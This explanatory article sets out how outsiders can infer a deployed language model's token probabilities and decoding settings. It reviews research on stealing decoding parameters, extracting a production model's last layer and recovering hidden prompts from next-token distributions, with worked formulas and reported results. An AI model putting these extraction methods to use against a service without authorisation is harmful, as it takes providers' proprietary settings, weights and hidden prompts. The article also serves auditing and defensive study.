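# How outsiders can infer the internal token probabilities of deployed language models

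## What is a model's internal probability distribution, and who would want it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability that each item in a fixed list of words and word fragments comes next. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in its figure gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate rule then picks one item, the software appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

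People who use a deployed model through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) usually see only the words it produces, while the probabilities stay on the server. Outsiders have several reasons to want these probabilities. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) named three ways to get them: read them from an interface that returns them, approximate them with the public model the service runs on, if there is one, or train a copy.

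### From scores to probabilities

The items in the list are tokens, and the list is the model's vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put its size at 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Inside the model, the text so far becomes a vector of numbers, the hidden state $h$, which in the LLaMA models has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. The last layer multiplies this vector by a large matrix $W$, and the result is one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. It can be any real number, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes it one:

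$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

A model with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, might assign them logits of 1.609, 0.916, 0.405 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The arithmetic is the same for a real vocabulary, which is thousands of times larger.

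A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. For the four tokens, the logprobs are −0.693, −1.386, −1.897 and −2.303. Programs use logprobs because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn a product of many tiny numbers into a sum. Each logprob above is the token's logit minus 2.303, the logarithm of 10, so the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so an outsider who has all the logprobs can recover the logits except for that shared constant.

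### How a decoding algorithm picks the token

The model's part ends with the probabilities. A decoding algorithm turns them into text. The simplest one, greedy search, takes the most probable token every time:

$$x_t = \arg\max_v \; p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the text so far. With the toy vocabulary it always emits A.

A strong first step can lead into a weak sentence, though. Suppose that the best token after A has probability 0.4, while the best token after B has probability 0.9. The pair that starts with A then has probability 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the pair that starts with B has 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Greedy search misses the better pair. Beam search aims at the most probable sequence as a whole:

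$$x_{1:n} = \arg\max \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Nobody can check every sequence, so beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial sequences, extends each by a token, and again keeps only the best. With two candidates, it finds the pair that starts with B. Asking for a longer text can also change its early words. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, beam search continued "Students opened their" with "doors to the public", but with "doors for the first time" when they requested one more token.

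Greedy and beam search always give the same output for the same input. Most other decoding algorithms draw each token at random. Pure sampling uses the model's own probabilities for the draw, so A comes up half the time and D one time in ten. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared pure sampling with beam search on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while pure sampling produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle. The paper attributes the nonsense to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up far too often.

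Temperature is one remedy. The algorithm divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p'_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.5$ the four probabilities are squared, to 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.345, gives about 0.725, 0.181, 0.065 and 0.029. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely, and one above 1 flattens the distribution (at $T = 2$ token A drops to 0.37). No token's probability ever reaches zero, so operators almost always combine temperature with a rule that cuts off the tail, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

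Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling are two such rules. Both keep a set $K$ of tokens, drop the rest, and rescale:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in K} p_j} \;\text{ for } i \in K, \qquad p'_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

In top-k sampling, $K$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 3$, token D is excluded and the probabilities of the others rise to 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. With $k = 1$, top-k sampling is the same as greedy search. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that a fixed $k$ is a problem because some contexts have hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two. They proposed nucleus sampling (also "top-p"), in which the size of $K$ varies because it is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, $K$ contains A and B, since A has a probability of only 0.50 and the two together reach 0.75.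 Their probabilities then become 0.667 and 0.333.

| Token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.725 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.278 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.167 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

Services can combine these settings, and their order affects the output. If temperature 0.5 comes first, A has a probability of 0.725, which passes the threshold of 0.7, so the nucleus contains only A and the output looks exactly like greedy search. If the nucleus comes first, A and B both remain, and the temperature then changes their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The usual order is temperature, then top-k, then nucleus; *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also applies temperature before top-k.

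### Inner and final distribution

Naseh and colleagues call the model's own probabilities, before any decoding settings are applied, the inner probability distribution. The second column of the table shows this distribution. The columns to its right show the final probability distribution, which is how likely the service as a whole is to emit each token. An outsider who sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers is estimating the final distribution, not the inner one.

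If the internal probabilities and the output frequencies are both known, the temperature is easy to calculate. At temperature 0.5, the service emits A four times as often as B, although A's internal probability is only twice B's. Dividing the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of 4 gives the temperature, 0.5. Naseh and colleagues prove that this works for any two surviving tokens even if top-k or nucleus sampling follows, because both tokens' probabilities are rescaled by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. The temperature can't be calculated this way without the internal probabilities. An output ratio of four to one fits this model at a temperature of 0.5, but it fits equally well a different model with internal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and no temperature setting.

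An outsider can infer the nucleus threshold less precisely. Dividing A's internal probability by its final one gives 0.50 / 0.667 = 0.75, the combined internal probability of A and B. Any threshold above 0.50 and up to 0.75 would have produced the same output at this step, so an outsider cannot tell from a single prompt that the operator chose 0.7.

An interface that returns logprobs may return either internal or final values. By default, vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, returns logprobs computed from the model's raw output, before temperature and penalties are applied. Whoever starts the server can switch it to "processed" values, computed after temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling are applied. For token A at temperature 0.5, the default setting returns −0.693 and the processed setting returns −0.322. A user who doesn't know the setting could mistake a final probability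 for an internal one.

Since outsiders mostly end up with estimates, they need a measure of how far off an estimate is. The common one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which for a true distribution $P$ and an estimate $Q$ is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an outsider runs a similar public model and gets 0.45, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.11 for the four tokens. The four terms of the sum are then 0.053, −0.028, −0.010 and −0.010, and the divergence is about 0.005. If the outsider instead mistakes the final distribution at temperature 0.5 for the inner one, the divergence is 0.144, nearly thirty times as much. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result (from 0.144 to 0.120 in the second example). The divergence is infinite if a token has zero probability under $Q$ but not under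 $P$, as happens when the nucleus column of the table is used as the estimate of the inner distribution.

### Who stands on either side

The developer trains the model, and the provider runs the service that uses it. They may be the same company or different ones. Naseh and colleagues gave Jasper and Perplexity as examples of providers whose products were, in 2023, essentially wrappers around developers' APIs.

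A model's developer and the provider of a service built on it may expose different things. The developer can return logprobs to programmers while a writing assistant built on the same model shows only finished paragraphs. Or the developer may publish the model's weights, so that anyone with the hardware can compute the inner distributions, while a company that hosts the model returns only text. The provider also chooses the decoding settings and often adds a hidden prompt before the user's words. The model computes its probabilities from the combined text, so the inner distribution inside the service is not quite the one the model would give for the user's words alone.

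What an outsider can achieve therefore depends on the starting position, which security researchers describe in a threat model that lists what the attacker can see, can do, and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a black-box attacker as one who can send queries but knows little or nothing else about the system, a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about it, and a range of gray-box cases in between. Carlini and colleagues consider an attacker who sees logprobs for a few top tokens, can send any prompt, can add a chosen number to a token's logit before the softmax (a logit bias, which some APIs offered), and wants part of the model's weights. They rule out any other leak, such as response time. The attacker in Naseh and colleagues sees generated text, can repeat a prompt at will, already has the internal probabilities of at least the top two tokens, and wants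 the decoding settings.

An audit checks whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes the auditor has a faithful copy of the claimed model. It also allows for a dishonest provider who recognises unusual test queries and sends only those to the genuine model.

### What the probabilities are good for

Rivals may want to copy a service's decoding settings because finding good settings takes human judgement. Naseh and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical search over nine configurations, with 100 paragraphs for each and 20 paid readers, would cost $63,000.

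The probabilities also reveal part of a model's architecture. Every set of logits is the matrix $W$ times a hidden state, so the logits from any number of prompts vary in only as many independent directions as the hidden state has entries. Counting those directions gives the model's width. Carlini and colleagues used this method to confirm widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

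Hidden prompts are a third target, because they affect the probabilities of the tokens that follow. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) posed the problem of recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered word for word 60% of a set of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. With Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, they recovered about 22% of the same set.

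The remaining two uses serve readers, customers and auditors. One is detecting machine-written text. Anyone who has a model's probabilities can compute how probable a given passage is under that model. Holtzman and colleagues found that text from beam search and top-k sampling was more probable than human writing, while text from pure sampling was less probable. A detector that looks only for high probability would miss text from pure sampling, so the decoding settings matter here too.

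Internal probabilities can also help check that a service runs the model it claims. A customer who pays a reseller for a named model has no direct way of knowing which model produced the text. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 endpoints on six platforms and found 7 statistically inconsistent with the claimed model. Its test needs no probabilities but relies on factual questions near the edge of a model's knowledge. An auditor who has the claimed model's probabilities can use ordinary responses instead. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each response by how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it, and counts the responses whose scores stay more than three standard deviations above a typical sample whatever the temperature. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch together, whereas a substitute model leaves individual responses that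 no temperature explains. Where an API returns logprobs, a customer can also compare them from one day to the next, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes. A shift can reveal a change of model, but a new system prompt or different hardware can also cause one, and the method does not try to tell these causes apart.

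## What are the three ways to obtain it, and what was shown for each?

The list of three ways comes from Naseh and colleagues, who mainly wanted to infer the decoding settings. The ACM's security group, SIGSAC, lists their paper among the award winners of its CCS conference. The paper describes a text service as a language model followed by a decoding algorithm, both black boxes, and its attack targets only the decoding algorithm.

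Naseh and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Students opened their" and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model's internal probabilities are 0.064 for "eyes" and 0.059 for "doors". After decoding, their final probabilities are 0.149 and 0.133. Repeated queries reveal the final probabilities, but the attack also needs the internal ones. Naseh and colleagues claim that the internal probabilities of the top two tokens are enough for every stage of the attack, but this is true for only some stages, as the formulas below show.

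### Three routes to the inner probabilities

The simplest route is direct access, where the service returns probabilities along with the text, as OpenAI's GPT-3 API did for the top few tokens. The outsider has to assume almost nothing about how the provider built the service, because the returned values already reflect any retraining or hidden prompt. However, the outsider has to be sure that the values are inner probabilities and not final ones.

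If the service returns only text, the outsider can run a reference model on the same prompt and use its probabilities instead. These are exactly right if the provider uses a public base model unmodified. Naseh and colleagues argue that the probabilities are also approximately right if the provider has only added a hidden prompt around the user's words, which they call prompt engineering. Both cases require that the provider has not changed the model's weights and that the outsider has picked the right model. Naseh and colleagues expect that outsiders could identify the model by comparing outputs, because few models were in common use in 2023 and decoding does not change the order of the tokens by probability, but they report no experiment on this.

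Model stealing is for the remaining case, in which the provider has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own data), so its weights differ from those of any public model. The outsider would use the model's answers to build a copy, then read the probabilities from the copy. Naseh and colleagues treat this as a parallel line of research and offer no method of their own.

Their scheme overlooks that a copy trained on a service's sampled text learns the final distribution, which is how often the service emits each token. If the service runs at temperature 0.5, a perfect copy of the four-token example gives A four times the probability of B, while the original model gives it twice. An outsider who mistook the copy's probabilities for the model's internal ones would conclude that the service uses no temperature setting.

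### Temperature from two tokens

The temperature formula follows from the softmax in two lines. For two tokens with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the denominator of the softmax is the same, so it drops out of the ratio of their inner probabilities:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{z_1 - z_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = z_1 - z_2$$

Temperature divides both logits by $T$. The denominator changes, but both tokens still share it, so the final probabilities $p'_1$ and $p'_2$ satisfy

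$$\ln\frac{p'_1}{p'_2} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{T}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)}$$

For A and B in the four-token example, this is the earlier calculation, ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5.

Top-k and nucleus sampling don't change this result, because their rescaling cancels out of the ratio. If the service applies top-k with $k = 3$ after the temperature, A rises to 0.746 and B to 0.187, but the ratio is still 4. Naseh and colleagues prove this separately for top-k, nucleus sampling and the two together, always with temperature first. Applying temperature last gives the same ratio.

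The formula does break down when the two tokens are equally likely, because both logarithms are then zero. Near ties are a practical problem, since the outsider only has counts from a finite number of queries. With $N$ queries, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{T}{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p'_1}+\frac{1}{p'_2}\right)}$$

For A and B at temperature 0.5, the error is 0.03 with 1,000 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. For "eyes" and "doors", the formula gives a temperature of about 0.72, but the two tokens are so close in probability that even 10,000 queries leave an error of about 0.24. Pairing "eyes" with a token that the service emits only 1% of the time would cut the error to about 0.03. The top two tokens, which an interface is most likely to reveal, can therefore be a poor pair to use. Naseh and colleagues used this same prompt in their temperature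 experiment and report margins of about 0.016. If their illustration shows the model's real probabilities, they must have used other pairs as well.

A later method avoids choosing a pair. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) derives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the temperature that makes the observed tokens most probable. It is the value of $T$ at which the logits of the tokens that came out add up to the sum the model would predict:

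$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} z^{(i)}_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[z^{(i)} \mid T\right]$$

In the four-token example, the expected logit is 1.094 at temperature 1 and 1.358 at temperature 0.5, so if a long run of draws has an average logit of 1.358, the estimated temperature is 0.5. Each position in a text can have its own distribution, so the outsider can use one ordinary text instead of repeating a prompt thousands of times. But the method requires the logits of the whole vocabulary, and it works only if the service has not cut off the tail of the distribution. If a service uses top-k with $k = 3$ at temperature 1, D never appears, the average logit is 1.216, and the method would give a temperature of about 0.72. The ratio of A to B is still 2, so the two-token formula correctly gives 1.

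### Nucleus threshold from one token

Rearranging the formula for nucleus sampling gives the total inner probability of the nucleus, which is the mass the service kept:

$$\sum_{j \in K} p_j = \frac{p_1}{p'_1}$$

For token A, this is the 0.75 found earlier, and the threshold is 0.7. The mass kept is always at least the threshold, and exceeds it by less than the probability of the last token admitted. In a real vocabulary, that token usually has a low probability, so the gap is small.

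Naseh and colleagues defend the estimate by arguing that a service using it would have the same final distribution. This is true for the prompt that produced the estimate, but it can fail for others. Suppose a second prompt gives four tokens inner probabilities of 0.40, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.09. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the first two tokens, which add up to 0.71, but a threshold of 0.75 keeps three.

An outsider can use the same discrepancy on more prompts to narrow the range. The original prompt puts the threshold above 0.50 and at most 0.75. The second prompt lowers the upper limit to 0.71. If a third prompt has top probabilities of 0.42, 0.26 and 0.12 and the service emits all three tokens but no others, the threshold must be above 0.68, because the top two tokens would otherwise have reached it. Together, the three prompts place it between 0.68 and 0.71.

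When a service combines temperature with a nucleus, the outsider first finds the temperature, applies it to the inner distribution, and only then takes the ratio. Two inner probabilities are no longer enough, because turning A's 0.50 into 0.725 means dividing its square by the sum of all four squares, including those of C and D. The outsider also has to assume an order for the two settings to say anything about the threshold. Final probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for A and B can come from temperature 0.5 followed by any threshold above 0.725 and up to 0.906, or from any threshold above 0.50 and up to 0.75 followed by the same temperature.

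Naseh and colleagues also give a second way to estimate the kept mass: adding up the inner probabilities of all tokens that appear in the output. For A and B, this is again 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. They recommend it for outsiders who lack exact inner probabilities. Working at the same time, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimate the threshold from a similar sum, averaged over two prompts, in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*.

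The sum helps when the outsider has only the similar public model from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.45 for A and 0.28 for B. The ratio for A then gives a kept mass of 0.675 and the ratio for B gives 0.84, while the sum gives 0.73, close to the true 0.75. There is no similar fallback for estimating temperature. With these probabilities, the formula estimates a true temperature of 0.5 as 0.34, even though the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.005. Two models can therefore be close overall but still differ substantially in the one ratio the formula uses.

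### The six stages

A real service might use any common decoding algorithm or combine several, so Naseh and colleagues arrange their tests as a six-stage flowchart.

In stage 1, the outsider tests whether the service samples at all by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Different answers show that it does, while identical answers point to greedy or beam search. Sampling is unlikely to be mistaken for either, because even if each of 50 tokens had a 99% chance of coming up, twenty sampled answers would be identical only about once in 23,000 attempts.

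Stage 2 separates greedy search from beam search by asking for a continuation one token longer each time. The earlier words sometimes change under beam search but never under greedy search. Stage 2 also estimates the beam size, which is the number of partial sequences the algorithm keeps. A beam of size nine starts from the nine most probable first tokens, so the first token of the final output must rank ninth or better. The outsider collects first tokens over many prompts and takes the worst rank as the estimate. In one of the paper's examples, beam search with a beam size of nine continued "The ship was lost, and the" with "rest of the crew", and "rest" was the model's ninth most probable next token. This stage also requires more than the top two tokens, because the outsider needs to know the order of the tokens down to the beam size.

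If the service does sample, stage 3 applies the temperature formula. A result close to 1 means that the service uses no temperature setting.

Stage 4 tests for top-k by counting distinct next tokens on several prompts. If the count is the same each time, it is $k$, since nucleus sampling would keep different numbers of tokens on different prompts. Every permitted token must appear at least once for the count to be right, and a token with probability 0.0001 has a 0.7% chance of staying unseen even after 50,000 queries. Naseh and colleagues therefore prefer prompts with many plausible continuations of similar probability.

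Stage 5 computes the ratio $p_1/p'_1$, after correcting for temperature. A value of 1 means the service cuts off no tokens. A lower value indicates nucleus sampling, provided stage 4 has ruled out top-k, which also lowers the ratio (to 0.90 in the four-token example with $k = 3$). One sentence in the paper's method section reverses this test, but the evaluation applies it correctly.

Stage 6 covers top-k followed by a nucleus. The ratio from stage 5 then varies from prompt to prompt, because the top $k$ tokens hold a different share of the probability each time. The outsider compares two prompts with top inner probabilities $p_1$ and $q_1$. If $S_k$ is the total inner probability of the top $k$ tokens at each prompt, then

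$$\frac{S_k^{(1)}}{S_k^{(2)}} = \frac{p_1/p'_1}{q_1/q'_1}$$

(The paper prints the right-hand side upside down.) The outsider tries values of $k$ until the ratio of the totals at the two prompts matches the observed ratio, then uses that $k$ to estimate the threshold. The equation assumes that the nucleus keeps the same share of the remaining probability at both prompts, which is only roughly true because it overshoots the threshold by varying amounts. The search also requires the inner probabilities of the top $k$ tokens, and $k$ may be 50 or more.

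### Results with direct access

Naseh and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small versions of GPT-2, using a software library that let them combine decoding settings freely. They also tested GPT-3, through OpenAI's API, and GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter open model from the research group EleutherAI. In every case they chose the settings themselves, then checked whether their method recovered them.

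For stage 2, they simulated 1,000 services with either greedy search or a beam of 2 to 10. The method told the two apart every time, and 40 prompts were enough to find the beam size with high accuracy. For temperature, 1,000 queries gave unusable estimates and 10,000 gave good ones. The nucleus threshold needed about 5,000. A selection of the estimates:

| Model | Setting estimated | True value | Estimate |
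|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Temperature, with top-k (k = 30) | 0.85 | 0.857 ± 0.016 |
| GPT-2 | Temperature, with top-k (k = 40) and nucleus (0.8) | 0.90 | 0.910 ± 0.017 |
| GPT-2 | Nucleus threshold | 0.90 | 0.899 ± 0.005 |
| GPT-3 | Temperature | 0.80 | 0.795 ± 0.006 |
| GPT-3 | Nucleus threshold | 0.90 | 0.903 ± 0.006 |
| GPT-Neo | Temperature | 0.90 | 0.915 ± 0.066 |
| GPT-Neo | Nucleus threshold | 0.90 | 0.910 ± 0.017 |

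When temperature was combined with other settings on GPT-2, all nine estimates of it were slightly high, by 0.002 to 0.010. The paper does not discuss why. Larger versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave similar accuracy. The GPT-3 tests covered only temperature and nucleus sampling, each separately, because OpenAI's API offered no top-k or beam search and, the authors found, ignored the nucleus sampling setting when a request also set the temperature.

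Finding $k$ took 700 queries for $k = 30$ and 8,000 for $k = 100$. At a temperature of 0.8, which makes rare tokens rarer, it took 1,500 and 20,000. Stage 6 was the least accurate. When the true $k$ was 40 and the true threshold was 0.80, the method estimated $k$ as 35 and the threshold as 0.833.

To judge whether such errors matter, the paper measured the KL divergence between the final distributions under the estimated and true settings. Two runs with identical settings had an average divergence of 0.0017, and runs with different settings typically exceeded 0.1. The GPT-2 temperature estimates scored between 0.001 and 0.008, much nearer to identical settings. The paper also reports p-values near 1 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but this is weaker evidence because a high p-value means only that the test found no difference.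 In a case study on Gemma and Llama models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* found its own test consistently better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov at detecting changed temperature and nucleus settings.

Finally, Naseh and colleagues ran all the stages together on 100 simulated services, each with a random combination of decoding algorithms and random values. The method identified the right combination in all 100.

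The cost is highest when a service uses both top-k and a nucleus, because the outsider then has to go through every sampling stage. The authors estimate that this takes about 400,000 queries of 5 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. At the prices OpenAI then charged for the four sizes of GPT-3, that came to $0.80, $1, $4 and $40. Even $40 is far less than the $63,000 they estimate for finding good settings with human readers. The query costs assume very short queries and a service that accepts 400,000 of them.

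### How far the evidence reaches

Direct access has by far the most support, since all the results above rely on it. However, those results come from the researchers' own set-ups. Naseh and colleagues state that they did not try to steal the settings of any real-world system. Ippolito and colleagues list several things that could mislead an outsider testing a live service. The service may return a stored answer to a repeated prompt or reuse the same random seed, either of which would make sampling look like greedy search. It may also spread requests over servers that run different models, or change its settings between releases.

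Ippolito and colleagues tested a real product, ChatGPT, in its December 2022 and January 2023 versions. They had no access to its internal probabilities, so they compared its answers with those of five GPT-3 versions and used the closest as a reference. Rate limits restricted them to between 115 and 500 samples per prompt. Their estimates of the nucleus threshold from four prompts were 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this figure, and the spread of 0.12 between prompts is far wider than the errors Naseh and colleagues report for their own set-ups.

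There is less evidence for the reference-model route. Naseh and colleagues tested it with one long story and one hidden prompt on small GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and their estimates stayed within 0.025 of the true values. To test the effect of a wrong reference, Ippolito and colleagues set up 100 systems with random nucleus thresholds and estimated each threshold twice, using probabilities from GPT-2 and then from Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. Davinci gave better estimates for systems built on GPT-3 and worse ones for all the others, and the error grew with the mismatch between the two distributions. An outsider using this route therefore needs to identify the underlying model first.

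Naseh and colleagues did not test model stealing. They knew of no successful attack on open-ended text generation, though earlier work had copied models for more constrained tasks, such as sentiment classification and translation. For a fine-tuned service that doesn't return probabilities, Naseh and colleagues use only the stages that need nothing but the generated text. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of several production models in 2024, but they needed an API that returned logprobs or accepted a logit bias. The last layer alone also can't give probabilities for a new prompt, because the rest of the model has to supply the hidden state.

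## How much can be learned from generated text alone?

If a service returns no probabilities and no public model can stand in for it, an outsider has only the generated text to work with. The outsider can send the same prompt many times and count how often each token comes first in the answer. With enough queries, they can estimate the final distribution as precisely as they like. But they can't recover the inner distribution this way, because different models at different temperatures can generate text with exactly the same probabilities.

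### Counting next tokens

If token $i$ comes first in $n_i$ of $N$ answers, its estimated final probability is $n_i/N$. At temperature 0.5, token A of the four-token example has a final probability of 0.725, so 10,000 independent queries should return it about 7,250 times, with a standard deviation of about 45.

The temperature formula needs the logarithm of the ratio of two such estimates. The logarithm of one estimate has a variance of about $1/(Np'_i) - 1/N$. The two counts also compete, since every answer that starts with A is one that can't start with B, and this adds $2/N$ to the variance of the difference between the two logarithms. The $1/N$ terms cancel, which leaves a standard error of

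$$\text{SE}\left(\ln\frac{\hat p'_1}{\hat p'_2}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p'_1}+\frac{1}{p'_2}\right)}$$

For A and B, the two fractions in the inner bracket are 1.4 and 5.5, so most of the error comes from the rarer token. The standard error is 0.026 with 10,000 queries and 0.083 with 1,000, or about 2% and 6% of the log ratio, which is ln 4 (1.386). The temperature estimate has the same relative errors, which give the earlier figures of 0.01 and 0.03. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of $N$, reducing the temperature error to 0.001 would take about 900,000 queries.

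An outsider who doesn't know how the model splits text into tokens can count words instead. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) does this to help judge whether a given text was in a model's training data. The method sends the text up to a certain word, repeats the query, and keeps only the first word of each answer. If the next word in the text is not among them, as often happens, the method gives partial credit for sampled words with a similar meaning. This avoids an estimate of zero, but the result no longer estimates the word's own probability. For example, if a model always writes "doctor" at a given point, "physician" will also score well, even if the model would never write it there.

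### Tokens that never appear

A token with final probability $p$ has a $(1-p)^N$ chance of not appearing in $N$ queries. Token D, whose final probability at temperature 0.5 is 0.029, has a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 queries. A token with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing even in 1,000. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about $3/p$ queries, which is about three million for a one-in-a-million token.

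Low temperatures make this worse. At temperature 0.1, A is 1,024 times as likely as B, and at 0.05 it is about a million times as likely. A thousand queries at 0.05 would almost certainly all return A, just as greedy search would. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* reports the same problem with longer texts. Different temperatures near zero produced the same text, so the text gave no basis for estimating the temperature.

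A count of zero is also ambiguous. The token may be rare, or top-k or nucleus sampling may have removed it.

### Why counting cannot reveal the temperature

Take a service with logits $z_i$ and temperature $T$, and a second service whose logits and temperature are both twice as large. The second service emits token $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{2z_i/2T}}{\sum_j e^{2z_j/2T}} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

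which is exactly the probability under the first. This holds for every token after every prompt. The probability of a longer text is a product of such terms, so it is the same too. No test that looks only at text can tell the two services apart, whatever the prompts and however many queries the outsider sends. The same argument works for any positive factor in place of 2.

Doubling the logits of the four-token example gives 3.22, 1.83, 0.81 and 0. A model with these logits has inner probabilities of 0.725, 0.181, 0.065 and 0.029. At temperature 1 it produces the same text as the original model at temperature 0.5. Such a model is easy to make, because multiplying the last matrix $W$ by 2 doubles every logit.

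Top-k and nucleus sampling are usually applied after the temperature, where they act on identical probabilities and so don't help tell the two models apart. If nucleus sampling comes first, the models' outputs can differ. At a threshold of 0.7, the original model keeps A and B, while the doubled one keeps only A. Raising the doubled model's threshold to 0.8 restores the match on this prompt, but a single threshold may not work for every prompt.

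How accurately a model's temperature can be estimated from its text depends on which model does the estimating. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* generated 200-token texts at temperatures from near 0 to 2.4 and estimated the temperature from the text. When the same model generated the text and estimated its temperature, the estimates were mostly accurate, except at the low and high ends of the range. When the two models were different, those in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably well. Pairs that included one of DeepSeek's distilled models (small models trained to imitate a larger one) typically gave estimates that were too high, which the paper attributes to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models. When either model was a Gemma or Phi, there was often little or no correlation between the true and estimated temperatures.

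The same method assigns temperatures to human writing. With Qwen3 14B Base, it gives 1.10 for jokes and 0.92 for Python code. People don't write at a set temperature, so these numbers only describe how the texts compare with one model's predictions.

Still, as long as the temperature stays fixed, it leaves only one number unknown for the whole service. In the example, the gap between the logits of A and C is 1.74 times the gap between A and B in both the original model and the doubled one. Counting therefore gives all the logit gaps between surviving tokens, up to a common factor. If the outsider learned the internal probability ratio of two tokens with unequal probabilities on one prompt, they could calculate that factor and then the internal ratios on every other prompt.

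Cutting off the tail also hides how much internal probability the dropped tokens had. For example, final probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333 could come from internal probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25 with a nucleus threshold of 0.7, or from 0.60 and 0.30 with a threshold of 0.8. So text alone doesn't determine the threshold either.

### What breaks the tie

The task is easiest when the interface lets the user choose the sampling settings. At temperature 1, with top-k and nucleus sampling switched off, the final distribution is the same as the inner one, so an outsider can measure it directly by counting how often each token appears. Ippolito and colleagues did this for GPT-3 Davinci with 1,000 samples. Other known temperatures also work, because multiplying the measured log ratio of two tokens' probabilities by the temperature gives the inner log ratio. At temperature 0.5, for example, a measured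 ratio of 4 means an inner ratio of 2, since 0.5 × ln 4 = ln 2. The outsider has to trust that the service applies the chosen settings.

A finished product such as a writing assistant usually offers no such control. The missing information then has to come from outside the text, which is why Naseh and colleagues need their three scenarios. One of the three, a copy trained only on the service's text, would not supply that information because the copy inherits the same ambiguity.

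### What text alone does settle

Some properties of a decoding algorithm don't depend on the size of the logits. For a fine-tuned service that returns only text, Naseh and colleagues list three: whether it samples at all (stage 1 of their flowchart), whether it uses greedy or beam search if it doesn't sample (stage 2), and the value of $k$ if top-k is the last step (stage 4).

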